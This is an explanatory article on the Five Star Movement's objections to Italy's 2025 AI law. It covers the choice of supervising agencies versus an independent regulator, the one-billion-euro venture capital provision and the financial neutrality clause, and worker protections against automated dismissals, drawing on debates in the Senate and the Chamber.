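# The Five Star Movement's opposition to Italy's 2025 artificial intelligence law

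## Government agencies or an independent authority

Italy's Law 132/2025 was the first national law on artificial intelligence in an EU member state to accompany the AI Act, the EU's own regulation on the subject. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government sent the bill to parliament in spring 2024. The Senate approved it in March 2025, the Chamber of Deputies amended it in June, and the Senate passed the final text on 17 September. The Five Star Movement, an opposition party led by the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte, voted against it. The party objected to supervision by government agencies, too little money and weak protection of workers.

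Article 20 of the law makes two government agencies Italy's national authorities for artificial intelligence. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes the development of AI. It also accredits and monitors the bodies that check whether a system conforms to the AI Act. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the systems themselves, can inspect them and impose fines, and is Italy's contact point for the EU institutions. The two agencies jointly run "sandboxes", controlled settings where developers can test a system under supervision.

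The prime minister appoints the ACN's director general after a cabinet decision and can dismiss them. The prime minister or a delegated minister chooses the head of AgID and sets that agency's policy direction. A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the two agencies. Its members are the two directors general and the head of the government's department for digital transformation.

Some powers stay outside this arrangement. The Bank of Italy, Consob (the stock market regulator) and Ivass (the insurance regulator) supervise AI in the financial sector. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and Agcom, the communications regulator, keep their existing powers. Gianni Rosa, the bill's rapporteur and a member of the prime minister's party, Brothers of Italy, counted the protection of the Garante's and Agcom's powers among the Chamber's improvements to the bill, according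 to Senato della Repubblica's *342a Seduta pubblica Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the verbatim record of the final Senate debate in September.

The Garante, by comparison, is an independent authority. Each chamber of parliament elects two of the Garante's four members, for a single seven-year term. EU law forbids the members to take instructions from anyone, and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Parties still pick the candidates, so politics has some influence, but the government cannot replace members because it dislikes one of their decisions.

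### What the Five Star Movement asked for

The party formally challenged the two agencies in March 2025, when Senator Luigi Nave tabled amendment 18.10 to what was then Article 18. The Greens and Left Alliance (AVS), Italia Viva and the Democratic Party tabled identical amendments, and the Senate rejected all four in one vote. Senato della Repubblica's *287a Seduta pubblica Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the record of the March sittings, shows that nobody from the four groups spoke on them. Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party then had one minute to speak on the article as a whole, and used it to complain that the Senate had found no time to discuss which authority should apply the AI Act.

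The party's reasons can only be found in its speeches. In the most relevant one, Senator Orfeo Mazzella told the chamber a story in which "a human named Mazzella" makes his colleagues uneasy by warning them about factories without workers. He then organises a public conference because he thinks a discussion among politicians is not enough. The conference produces a proposal for an independent observatory to watch over AI, made up of members of different professions, technology experts and ordinary citizens. Parliament adopts the proposal, but the story ends with an alarm clock ringing, implying that it was a dream.

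Mazzella's observatory would monitor the technology and make sure that its use respected human rights and the dignity of work. He did not give it powers to inspect or fine, so it would have worked alongside a regulator rather than replacing one. The next day, the government accepted a faintly similar proposal in a non-binding motion by Basso. The majority had reworded the motion so that the government undertook only to consider creating an observatory on digital human rights within the prime minister's office, which was close to the reverse of what Mazzella had in mind.

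Another Five Star amendment would have given the national AI authorities the task of designing training programmes for unemployed people, without changing their relationship to the government. Senator Elisa Pirro spoke for it in the March debate, according to the Senate record.

In June the bill reached the floor of the Chamber of Deputies. Antonio Ferrara, a minority rapporteur for the Five Star Movement, attacked the text as vague and unfunded and warned against a future run by algorithms that nobody controls. His colleague Emma Pavanelli complained that citizens could not find out who decides what, and by which criteria. Neither asked for an independent authority, but two Democratic Party deputies did in the same sitting (Camera dei Deputati, 2025). Andrea Casu called the division of powers among AgID, the ACN and the Garante a "stew" that would complicate an already complex picture. Alberto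 Pandolfo praised the agencies' staff but said the agencies were not independent.

The pattern was the same in September. Marco Lombardo of Azione, a small centrist party, argued that independent authorities should do the job, not agencies that the government sets up and staffs. Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party said his group had proposed a single authority because the government's design mixed too many things. Mazzella and Nave did not take up the point. On this evidence, explicit calls for an independent regulator came mainly from other opposition parties. The Five Star Movement supported a change to the article and wanted a civic watchdog, but spent most of its speaking time on other complaints.

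Nicita had given the most concrete reason for concern in March, when he cited the recent use of "certain software" for which nobody had established who was responsible. Other senators in the debate named the Paragon affair, a surveillance case whose targets included journalists and priests, according to the Democratic Party's Francesco Boccia. If the state may be misusing a technology, a supervisor whose head the prime minister can dismiss is poorly placed to investigate. This argument is stronger for public uses of AI than for private ones, such as a company's recruitment software.

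### The majority's answer and the test in the AI Act

Andrea De Priamo of Brothers of Italy replied to Nicita in the same debate. According to the Senate record, he said that two agencies would coordinate the application of EU rules better, and that a national AI strategy can only work in coordination with the government. He added that the agencies were free and independent in their activities "by definition and by law". The government's impact analysis of the bill also called them independent. In the Chamber, Gaetana Russo of the same party said the government had deliberately chosen to rely on existing bodies rather than create a new authority. There is a practical case for that choice, since existing agencies already have staff and offices, while a new regulator would need a statute, a board and recruitment.

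The two halves of De Priamo's answer are hard to reconcile. Close coordination with the government is desirable in a body that promotes AI or carries out a strategy, but critics were worried about it in a body that may have to fine a ministry. AgID and the ACN do both kinds of work, and De Priamo did not distinguish between the two roles in his reply.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This wording concerns how an authority behaves. It does not prescribe who appoints the authority's head, and it leaves member states free to designate existing bodies. A government agency can meet the standard if the government does not interfere in individual cases, so De Priamo was probably right that the AI Act does not rule out the choice of two agencies as such, whether or not that choice was wise.

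The AI Act is stricter, though, about high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes. For these, Article 74 requires a state to designate either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, which come from the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing. Under that directive, a government may appoint the authority's members but may not instruct them, and may remove them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify. The ACN's position under the prime minister is hard to reconcile with these conditions.

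In its November 2024 opinion on the draft, the European Commission reminded the Italian government of the level of independence that supervisors in those fields need. Dafne Musolino of Italia Viva also cited the Commission's comments in the March debate, but to argue that the draft overlapped with the AI Act in places and was more restrictive in others. The Garante had already put itself forward in March 2024, in a note to parliament and the government that cited its independence and its experience with automated decisions.

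Article 20 resolves only part of this. It preserves the Garante's existing powers over personal data but does not designate it as a supervisor under the AI Act. The Garante could therefore have authority over the data a police system uses, while the law names no fully independent body to check the system's accuracy, documentation or human oversight. This objection is narrower than the general one against government agencies and seems legally stronger, but Ferrara, Pavanelli and Mazzella did not raise it in their speeches.

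### What parliament left to the government

The law settles who supervises AI and leaves much of the rest to legislative decrees. The government writes these under a delegation, a power that parliament grants within stated principles and deadlines. Parliament gave the government twelve months to adapt Italian law to the AI Act through these decrees. The text of the delegation, which the Senate approved in March and the Chamber did not alter, requires the decrees to give the authorities the power to demand information from suppliers, inspect remotely or on site without notice, check the testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, and impose the penalties in the AI Act. The government must also write rules for police use of AI. It must obtain opinions from the parliamentary committees, the regions and local authorities, and the Garante before adopting the decrees.

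A second delegation, on unlawful uses of AI, allows the government to create new criminal offences, set the conditions for criminal liability, and regulate the burden of proof in civil claims for damages. It also covers the use of AI in criminal investigations. The committees have sixty days to give an opinion, after which the government can proceed without one.

Mazzella objected to this method in a Senate debate in September. He argued that by passing a delegating law, parliament gave up a further stage of discussion and left the rules to the executive alone. He thought all members should have studied the subject, not just those on the committees. Pavanelli had made a related complaint in the Chamber of Deputies in June. At her party's request, a Chamber committee had held an inquiry into AI at the start of the legislature and had unanimously approved its report. She said the majority had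 then used none of it.

The objection is fair, but the party did not apply it consistently. In March, Mazzella himself had signed an amendment that would have added another delegation, authorising the government to introduce specific penalties for companies and public bodies that use AI improperly. The amendment set no range for the penalties and did not define improper use. Mazzella's objection is also stronger against the second of the law's two delegations, which lets the government decide what counts as a crime within fairly broad criteria. In the first, the AI Act already fixes most of the powers and the maximum fines, so the government has less discretion.

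The government directs the two agencies and, under the first delegation, also writes the rules on how they investigate and punish. Neither side linked this power to the dispute over independence. In 2026 the government submitted a draft decree on the authorities' powers to parliament for an opinion, as government act 421. The twelve months for using the delegation ran from 10 October 2025, when the law took effect. The general rules on such delegations add three months if the committees' deadline for an opinion falls in the last thirty days of that period or after it ends.

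A similar concern arose on a smaller scale over the courts. Under the bill, the Ministry of Justice regulates how ordinary courts use AI. A Democratic Party amendment would have required the ministry to consult the judiciary's self-governing council and the national bar council first. Five Star senator Elena Sironi added her signature to the amendment and argued that leaving out the people who practise law could put the justice system at risk. The Senate rejected the amendment.

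### "Unlawful interference" and the ethics committees

Mazzella's most specific criticisms in September concerned two of the Chamber's changes. The first was a clause in Article 3 requiring that the use of AI not harm the freedom of democratic debate through unlawful interference, whoever causes it. Mazzella asked who would decide what counts as unlawful. He pointed out that the clause had no procedure, supervising body, penalty or role for the courts, and he feared a large grey area that could allow general surveillance or prior censorship. Rosa described the same clause as an extra limit on AI, meant to protect state sovereignty and citizens' rights.

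Mazzella was right about the drafting, but the danger he described is less immediate because Article 3 sets out general principles without a procedure, so it gives no official the power to remove anything. The clause could matter later if the government relied on it when writing the decrees on unlawful AI content, since the delegation provides for tools to block and remove such material. His complaints about the clause and the delegation would then concern the same danger.

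The second change concerned health research. Article 8 makes it easier for public bodies and non-profit organisations to use patients' personal data to build medical AI systems, by treating this use as a matter of significant public interest. The Senate's first text required approval from the relevant ethics committees, but the Chamber removed that condition. In the September debate, as recorded by the Senato della Repubblica, Mazzella argued that this left the organisation that holds the data to protect the public interest, without a prior check, and gave citizens only remedies after the event.

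Mazzella had a good case that something was lost, but his last claim overstates the loss. Under Article 8, researchers still have to notify the Garante and wait thirty days before starting, during which the Garante may block the project. An independent authority therefore still performs a prior check, though it checks different things. An ethics committee considers whether a study is justified and how it treats the people involved, and the study needs its approval. The Garante considers data protection, and the project can go ahead without a response from it.

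### Servers, national security and weapons

The longest dispute in the March debate was over where the state should keep its AI systems. In committee, the majority had added a rule to Article 6 requiring systems for public use to run on servers in Italy. On the floor, Basso and Nicita proposed limiting the rule to strategic data and requiring any satellite transmission to use infrastructure under exclusively national control. Brothers of Italy had a similar amendment on strategic data. The co-rapporteur, Tilde Minasi, first supported that amendment, but after the government opposed it, she said she had made a mistake. The amendment's author withdrew it. Matteo Renzi, the leader of Italia Viva, alleged that a telephone call from the prime minister's office had changed the majority's mind, which Minasi denied.

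Stefano Patuanelli, who leads the Five Star senators, signed the Democratic Party's amendment. He mocked the majority as sovereigntists who refused to keep data important to national security on Italian servers. He suggested they meant to send the data to China or, more probably, the United States. He also said that when senators asked in committee why the government opposed their amendments, the government replied that it was against them because it was against them.

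Lucio Malan, the leader of the Brothers of Italy senators, made the good point that the bill already put all public systems on Italian servers, so both amendments would have narrowed the obligation. Bruno Marton of the Five Star group announced that he would vote differently from his colleagues. He argued that a server's location hardly matters if strong encryption protects access to it. He was worried about the satellite link, particularly Starshield, the American military counterpart of the Starlink network. His argument was technically sharper than Patuanelli's, and Malan's answer did not resolve his concern because the bill had no rule on transmission.

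Three months later the government proposed deleting the server rule, and the Chamber's committees agreed. The opposition split over this. Casu thought the deletion corrected a mistake but left strategic data without enough protection, while Francesca Ghirra of AVS called it an error. According to the Chamber's record of the sitting, Pavanelli cited it as proof of confusion, since the majority was abolishing a rule it had proposed itself. Ferrara accused the government of leaving strategic data in foreign hands while calling it Italian.

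When the bill came back to the Senate, Basso read aloud Malan's March defence of the wide rule and proposed a motion asking for a commitment to consider protecting at least the strategic data. Mazzella added the signatures of the Five Star members of the two committees in charge of the bill. The Senate rejected the motion.

Events supported the party's position more clearly on this point than on any other in the dispute. The majority had defended the broad obligation as the more patriotic option and then dropped it. Article 5 retains a weaker provision, under which public purchasing should favour suppliers that process strategic data in data centres in Italy. This is only a preference, and it does not cover satellites.

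Article 6 also exempts AI activities for national security, national cybersecurity and defence from the law, and leaves the detailed rules to later decrees of the prime minister. Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva objected that the bodies concerned would be able to use AI regardless of what parliament had written. The exemption covers the ACN's own work on national cybersecurity, even though the agency supervises the AI systems of others.

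The Five Star Movement proposed banning AI in offensive weapons. Pavanelli listed the ban first among the amendments that the majority had rejected, and AVS demanded the same in the Chamber. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, so an Italian ban would have had to come from a national law, whether this one or another. The majority could have cited that exclusion as a reason to leave military uses out of this bill too, but doing so leaves a gap in both EU and national law.

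## How much money the law provides

The law's only large sum is in Article 23, which allows public investment of up to one billion euros in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. The Five Star Movement said this was far too little, while the Democratic Party said the law provided no new money.

### What Article 23 pays for

Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the text that went to the final vote, requires the investments to take the form of equity or quasi-equity. An equity investor receives shares in the company, which gain value if it grows and can become worthless if it fails. Quasi-equity is something between a share and a loan, such as a loan that later converts into shares. Neither is a grant. The company can spend the money on staff or equipment, but the public investor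 hopes to sell its stake later at a profit.

Small and medium-sized companies can receive the money at any stage from testing an idea to expansion. Larger companies qualify if they are highly innovative and could become "national technology champions". All need an operating base in Italy, but the article does not require Italian owners.

The money comes from an existing public fund, the Fondo di sostegno al venture capital, which parliament created in the budget law of December 2018 to invest in young companies. CDP Venture Capital, an investment firm owned mainly by the state-controlled development bank Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), manages the investments. It can set up new funds or co-invest through funds it already runs. In an opinion published by the Chamber of Deputies, a committee advised clarifying whether co-investment meant combining new funds with existing ones, but the Chamber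 did not change the article.

The ACN has a representative on the governing bodies of these funds, so it will help run funds that own shares in some of the companies it supervises. The Five Star speakers did not raise this in the September debate, although it would have supported the case against the agency's role.

Article 23 redirects money that the state had already set aside for venture capital, rather than adding new spending. It sets a maximum but no yearly amounts and no deadline for the fund to invest. The money must be used to buy stakes in companies, so it cannot pay for teachers, university computers or lower electricity bills.

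The manager's plans for the billion also predated the law. FIRSTonline's *artificial intelligence CDP Venture Capital launches Frontech digital start up accelerator*, an article online by May 2024, reported that the firm's 2024–2028 plan dedicated one billion euros to AI. The government sent the bill to parliament that spring, so the plan may have anticipated it. By June 2025, three months before the final vote, CDP Venture Capital's *Fondo Artificial Intelligence* was advertising a 500-million-euro fund for AI, cybersecurity and quantum start-ups. The firm's undated paper *Italia* assigns half of the billion to its AI fund. The paper credits the money to the EU's AI Act, apparently by mistake, since the AI Act allocates nothing to national investment firms.

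Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of the bill, said openly that the billion was possible "first of all thanks to CDP", as Cruciani (2025) reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*. He defended the method by arguing that public money should go to projects after a case-by-case assessment. *Italy AI Law 132/2025* (2026), an OECD analyst's summary of the law, accurately describes the billion as "state-backed venture capital".

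### The financial neutrality clause

Under Article 27, the financial neutrality clause, carrying out the law must not create new or greater costs for the public budget. Public bodies must perform their new tasks with the staff and money they already have. Article 19 applies the same rule to a new committee of ministers that coordinates public bodies and foundations working on AI. The committee's members receive no fees or expenses.

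Article 21 does authorise spending 300,000 euros a year in 2025 and 2026 on experiments with AI in the foreign ministry's services to citizens and companies. Even this money comes from the foreign ministry's share of a reserve that the budget had set aside for future laws. The two-year total of 600,000 euros is less than a thousandth of the figure in Article 23.

Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party read out the neutrality clause in the September Senate debate and said the law "does not allocate a euro". He compared the billion to Mussolini's tanks, which the regime supposedly moved around to make its army look larger. His party had made the same complaint in June, when Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) listed missing resources first among the bill's faults.

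Basso's claim ignores the foreign ministry's 600,000 euros but is otherwise fair. The law allows an existing fund to invest up to a billion euros in a particular group of industries. AI companies may therefore get money that would otherwise have gone to others, but the law doesn't add to the fund.

### Nave's argument and the replies

Speaking for the Five Star Movement on 17 September 2025 in his declaration of vote, the speech that explains a parliamentary group's final vote, Senator Luigi Nave said that announcing a billion euros was not enough to build a national technology sector, according to the Senate's record. He said France had committed 100 billion euros, with a strong industrial component, while Germany had formed partnerships with global companies and invested in research and training. He predicted that Italy would end up buying finished products from foreign suppliers, and that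 a government that talked constantly about sovereignty would make the country technologically subordinate.

Ferrara had also complained in the Chamber in June about money. But the party proposals Nave listed in September concerned weapons, workers' involvement, transparent algorithms, personal data and the environment, and he named no alternative sum. Basso was more specific. He listed the Democratic Party's proposals for a national consortium that would give small companies and researchers credits for computing time, and for a fund to train workers, managers and public employees. Nave did not endorse these proposals in his speech.

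Licia Ronzulli of Forza Italia, a party in the governing majority, spoke just before Nave and answered Marco Lombardo of Azione, who had said that China was investing 200 billion. Ronzulli remembered his figure as 11 billion and called the comparison senseless, because China has 1.4 billion people and an economy of almost 18,000 billion, against Italy's 60 million people and 2,300 billion. She said that Japan, with a population and economy about twice the size of Italy's, was a better comparison, and that it had invested one billion, the same as Italy.

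Adjusting for the size of the economy is sensible, but it does not help her argument much in the case of China. On her own figures, Italy's billion is about 0.04 per cent of its annual output, and China's 11 billion is about 0.06 per cent. On Lombardo's figure of 200 billion, China's share would be about 25 times Italy's. The adjustment helps even less with France, whose economy is only about a third larger than Italy's. Nave made this point with some sarcasm, remarking that France does not have China's population either.

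Andrea De Priamo of Brothers of Italy instead answered that the government had put in this billion and that, as far as his party knew, previous governments had not. That may be true of money set aside specifically for AI, but the fund that provides the billion dates from the first government of Giuseppe Conte, a coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League. Luigi Di Maio, then the leader of the Five Star Movement, was the minister responsible when the decree with the fund's rules came out in June 2019. Nave could have claimed part of the credit for his party, but he had already spoken and could not reply.

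De Priamo also conceded to the opposition that Europe's gap with the United States and China had more to do with years of investment than with regulation. If so, the size of the Italian investment matters a great deal, and comparing it with investment by earlier Italian governments does little to show whether it is large enough.

### Testing the comparisons with France and Japan

Nave's French figure refers to investors' pledges, which were overwhelmingly private and foreign. In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France, mostly for data centres. The United Arab Emirates promised between 30 and 50 billion, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield promised 20 billion by 2030. The pledges had no common end date; Macron spoke of "the coming years". France had not committed 100 billion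 euros of public money, though a listener could easily have understood that from Nave.

A fair comparison would match the French pledges with private pledges in Italy. Microsoft, for example, announced 4.3 billion euros for Italian data centres and training in October 2024, and the Emirates promised to invest 40 billion dollars in Italy across several industries in the same month as the Paris summit. France would probably still be well ahead on AI, but by less than a hundred to one.

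The closest French counterpart to CDP Venture Capital is Bpifrance, a public investment bank, which announced in February 2025 that it would put up to 10 billion euros into AI by 2029. Basso was probably referring to this when he told the Senate that France had provided more than 10 billion to help companies adopt AI. Bpifrance also lends money, so the comparison is imperfect, but a ratio of about ten to one is much more defensible than Nave's and still supports his conclusion that Italy is investing far less than France.

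Ronzulli's figure of one billion euros for Japan, by contrast, is too low. She gave no source or period for it, but it roughly matches the Japanese government's AI budget for a single year, whereas Italy's billion has no time limit and may take several years to invest. Basso answered her with a figure of 10,000 billion yen, or about 65 billion dollars. Japan did announce public support on that scale in November 2024, most of which Ronzulli's figure leaves out. But that support runs to 2030, includes loan guarantees, and goes largely to the semiconductor industry, so Basso's figure overstates what Japan spends on AI alone.

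All these speakers compared a total for another country with the amount in one article of an Italian law, but Italy also spends public money on AI outside this law. The paper *Italia* by CDP Venture Capital mentions the Leonardo supercomputer, run by the university consortium Cineca, and a new "AI factory" in Bologna, selected by the European Commission, which will have another supercomputer. Nave did not mention either. These projects weaken the claim that Italy is doing almost nothing, though they do not add to the money the law provides.

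### Energy and training

Nave spent much of his speech on electricity. He said that large AI systems need a great deal of it and that high prices were already hurting Italian companies and families. He said Italy could not have an independent and competitive AI industry unless the government dealt with energy costs.

In 2024 wholesale electricity cost about 108 euros per megawatt-hour in Italy, about 80 in Germany and less than 60 in France. Macron used France's plentiful nuclear power to attract the data centres behind the 109 billion, so Nave's two complaints are connected, because part of the French advantage he attributed to commitment comes from energy. An AI law is not an obvious way to lower Italian electricity prices, because they depend heavily on gas. The argument about energy is also weaker for the companies that Article 23 supports, since a start-up that adapts existing models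 uses far less electricity than a data centre that trains new ones.

Nave said that the law ignored the training of young people, teachers and professionals, while some countries already taught AI in primary schools. "Ignored" is too strong, because Article 24 instructs the government to write decrees that provide for courses in using AI, strengthen science and technology in school curricula, and add AI to university and higher technical courses. Professional bodies are to offer training to their members. Article 22 also lets secondary schools arrange university-level activities for very able pupils.

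But Article 24 provides no money for any of this, and under the neutrality clause, funds for courses have to come from existing budgets or a separate law. Antonino Germanà of the League, one of the governing parties, raised a concern close to Nave's criticism, although he was announcing a vote in favour. He welcomed the training provisions but asked that they not remain "on paper" and that they become concrete investments. He added that small companies lacked the resources to start AI projects and needed tax credits and technical advice.

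Susanna Camusso of the Democratic Party said that only about 26 per cent of Italian companies invested in training for technological and digital innovation, and that 70 per cent of those had more than 250 employees. Her figures came from the CNEL, a public advisory council on the economy and labour. Equity for start-ups does little about this lack of training, because most small companies need to learn to use AI and are not developing it.

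A draft decree on training, which also covered the authorities and work, came in June 2026, about nine months after the final vote. Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the technical report on the draft, placed it under the delegation in Article 24. Schools and professional bodies had waited those nine months for the rules that Nave had said were missing.

### Investments since the law passed

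No total for investments under Article 23 appears to have been published, so it is unclear how much of the billion euros had reached companies by late 2026. CDP Venture Capital's *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2025* reports that the firm approved 763 million euros of investments in 2025, 45 per cent more than in 2024. That figure covers all of the firm's funds and every industry, and the law was in force for less than three months of 2025. Still, it suggests that the firm could invest a billion euros over several years without difficulty.

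The clearest AI project is SophIA, a national centre that turns university research on AI and cybersecurity into companies. CDP Venture Capital launched it in September 2026 with 27.5 million euros, as reported in Teleborsa's *CDP Venture Capital*. The centre aims to support more than 20 ventures over three years, or little more than a million euros each. The money comes from the firm's AI and technology transfer funds. Even if all the money counted towards Article 23, it would be less than 3 per cent of the ceiling.

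In June 2026 the firm also signed an agreement with Bpifrance to invest together in young companies working on AI and other advanced technologies, and in each country's venture capital funds, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Cdp Venture Capital*. The agreement could give Italian start-ups access to French capital, which makes it a more practical response to the gap with France than the exchange in the Senate.

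The 2026 budget law brought back a larger tax deduction for companies that buy advanced machinery and software, including AI systems. The deduction helps companies that want to use AI and have profits to deduct from, but it is not a fund for AI.

The billion is large by the standards of Italian venture capital. Italian and foreign investors put a total of 679 million euros into Italian start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Teleborsa's *Venture capital, investimenti in startup italiane salgono a 679 milioni*. At that pace, the ceiling in Article 23 equals about nine months of investment in the whole market. If CDP Venture Capital uses most of it, the money could help young AI companies considerably. But Nave was talking about a bigger goal, a national industry with its own infrastructure and skills. CDP Venture Capital partly agrees with him on this. Its paper says that a competitive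 AI sector needs more than capital, and that only 10 per cent of Italy's small and medium-sized companies use AI.

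## Protection of workers and of people subject to automated decisions

Two articles of the law deal with employment in general. Article 11 sets principles for using AI at work, and Article 12 creates an observatory at the labour ministry. The Five Star Movement tabled 21 amendments to these articles on the floor of the Chamber of Deputies alone, and parliament adopted none.

### The principles, the duty to inform and the observatory

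Under Article 11, employers are to use AI with the aim of improving working conditions, protecting workers' physical and mental health, and raising the quality of work and productivity. Its use must be safe, reliable and transparent, and must respect human dignity and the confidentiality of personal data. It must not discriminate by sex, age, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions, or personal, social and economic conditions. The article sets no penalty for breaking these rules.

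The one concrete obligation in Article 11 is to tell workers when the employer uses AI, "in the cases and in the manner" laid down in Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997, which lists what employers must disclose to their staff. That obligation dates from 2022, so Article 11 only repeats it.

The observatory must draw up a strategy for AI at work, monitor its effect on the labour market, identify the sectors it affects most, and promote training. The labour minister or a representative chairs it, and the minister chooses its members by a decree that was due in early January 2026, ninety days after the law took effect. Members receive no fees or expenses, and the article repeats the law's financial neutrality clause for the observatory. According to Camera dei deputati's *Allegato A* (2025), the annex to the record of 24 June, the budget committee asked for this clause to be reworded.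 The rewording was the only change the Chamber made to either article, and it added no money.

Article 12 does not guarantee seats for trade unions or employers, which the Democratic Party and Italia Viva had proposed. Susanna Camusso of the Democratic Party, a former leader of the CGIL union, complained in March that the observers would have no direct experience of what they were observing. In September the Senate also rejected a Democratic Party amendment that would have put the labour minister on the committee of ministers that coordinates AI policy.

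### What the Five Star Movement proposed

In his declaration of vote, Senator Luigi Nave said that the bill did nothing to prevent the indiscriminate replacement of workers, did not ban "algorithmic dismissals", and provided no money for training, retraining or helping people into new jobs. He also said that citizens had no adequate way to understand, monitor and contest automated decisions that affected them.

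The deputy Davide Aiello proposed an amendment prohibiting dismissal "on the basis of" a decision taken by an algorithm or an automated system. The party's senators had proposed no such ban when they amended the work articles in March. Aiello's wording did not settle whether the manager or the algorithm has taken the decision when the manager simply follows a score.

One of the more precise amendments would have voided any measure an employer took using an automated system without first informing the worker, who could also have claimed damages. Valentina Barzotti's proposals would have given workers an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, a human contact for every process, and a conciliation procedure with human review. Unions would have been able to sue on workers' behalf. Riccardo Tucci proposed a general right to access and contest decisions made with AI.

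In the Senate, Gabriella Di Girolamo and Nave had proposed that employers provide continuous training for staff who use AI, in wording close to the AI literacy duty already in the AI Act. They also wanted to classify all AI used in employment as high-risk, and to have the observatory protect creative work and promote new professions. Some of the drafting in the Senato della Repubblica's booklet of amendments is careless. The high-risk proposal was attached to an article on healthcare, and its last item was worded as a recommendation that certain systems "should be" classified as high-risk. The observatory proposal assigned duties to a "committee" that the article did not create.

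### The majority's reply

In the March debate, Camusso said that when senators asked for specific protections during the committee stage, the rapporteurs answered that existing legal rules already covered them. She found this hard to reconcile with the claim that AI would transform everything, and asked whether everything was changing or staying the same.

Licia Ronzulli of Forza Italia gave the majority's fullest public answer. According to the Senato della Repubblica, she said in March that AI could raise productivity without necessarily destroying jobs, and that the bill established a duty of transparency in automated decisions. In September she told the chamber that people who feared for their jobs were mistaken, and pointed to continuous training, labour market observatories and protection against discrimination.

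She credits the bill with a transparency duty that was already three years old. The rapporteurs' answer is better, but its strength depends on what existing law gives a particular worker.

### A dismissal based on a score

A hypothetical warehouse worker was hired in 2020 on a permanent contract by a company with 200 employees. Software scores everyone's speed and errors. When this worker's score falls below a threshold, the system recommends dismissal, and a manager signs the letter without checking anything.

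Italian law gives considerable protection to a worker dismissed over a low score from software. The employer must give written reasons and, if the case goes to court, prove a just cause or a justified reason, which a low score alone does not establish. In a dismissal for poor performance, the employer must normally send a written charge, allow five days for a reply, and then show that the worker fell well short of what the job required and was at fault. The worker has 60 days to challenge the dismissal and another 180 to go to court. An employer who cannot explain how the software reached its score will probably struggle to prove its case.

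People hired since March 2015 who win a dismissal case usually receive compensation. Judges order reinstatement only in certain cases, for example when the dismissal was discriminatory or the alleged misconduct never happened.

Legislative Decree 152/1997 requires employers to explain an automated system's purpose, its logic, the data and main parameters it uses, and how people check and correct its decisions. But since 2023 this duty has covered only "fully" automated systems, so the company could argue that the manager's signature takes its software outside the rule. Systems protected by trade secrets are also exempt.

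Five Star tabled two amendments in both chambers to address these gaps. One would have deleted the word "fully". The other would have required employers to disclose that they use such a system, what it is for and which aspects of the job it affects, even when they invoke secrecy. These amendments attracted less attention than the proposed ban, but they would have been among the most useful changes to Article 11. The majority's argument that the law already protects workers does not address them.

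Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissal has such effects. Even if a contract or consent exception allows the decision, the worker can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Having someone sign off on the decision without really reviewing it should not remove this right. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about credit scoring, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the final decision depends heavily on it. In 2025 it added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let the data protection authority or a court weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

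Nave was therefore wrong if he meant there was no right to contest an automated decision. He knew about Article 22, because he had tabled an amendment in March to mention it in the bill. His criticism is fairer if he meant that the Italian law does not make the right easier to find or use, since a dismissed warehouse worker is unlikely to know the European court's rulings on credit scores.

The AI Act should eventually provide more protection before anyone loses a job. It classifies systems that companies use to recruit, monitor, evaluate or dismiss workers as high-risk, with limited exceptions. Suppliers must test and document these systems. Employers must assign competent people to oversee them and inform workers and their representatives before using them.

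These duties were due to apply from August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date, 2 December 2027, applies to employment systems, and the second to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Our warehouse worker, if dismissed in late 2026, could not rely on the high-risk duties.

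Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. Lawyers can argue about whether it already applies, because the Omnibus did not postpone the article itself but did postpone the chapter that defines which systems are high-risk. Barzotti's amendment would have put much the same right into Italian law. In June 2025 the majority could reasonably have called the amendment a duplicate, but the delay has since made it look more useful.

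Aiello's ban would mainly have added a clear rule in advance, instead of leaving a judge to assess arguments afterwards. EU law would have permitted the ban, since the AI Act allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Aiello's text cited the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which requires a human to take any decision to terminate the contract of someone such as a delivery rider. The Five Star proposal would have extended a similar protection to warehouse workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

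### Automated decisions outside the workplace

Nave also said that administrative courts had already ruled against public bodies' use of algorithmic measures without qualified human involvement, and that the bill ignored those rulings. His criticism overlooks Article 14, which allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions. An official remains solely responsible for the outcome, and people must be able to find out how the system works and trace its use. The article creates no special procedure for contesting a decision, but people can still use the ordinary appeals against administrative acts.

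Another of the party's amendments would have banned discriminatory or opaque profiling to set insurance premiums. A second, by Alfonso Colucci, concerned the transparency of SARI, the police's facial recognition system. A third, by Antonio Ferrara, would have required certification for algorithms in the public and private sectors. AssoSoftware, the trade association of Italian software companies, listed the last two in its summary of the amendments before the Chamber's committees.

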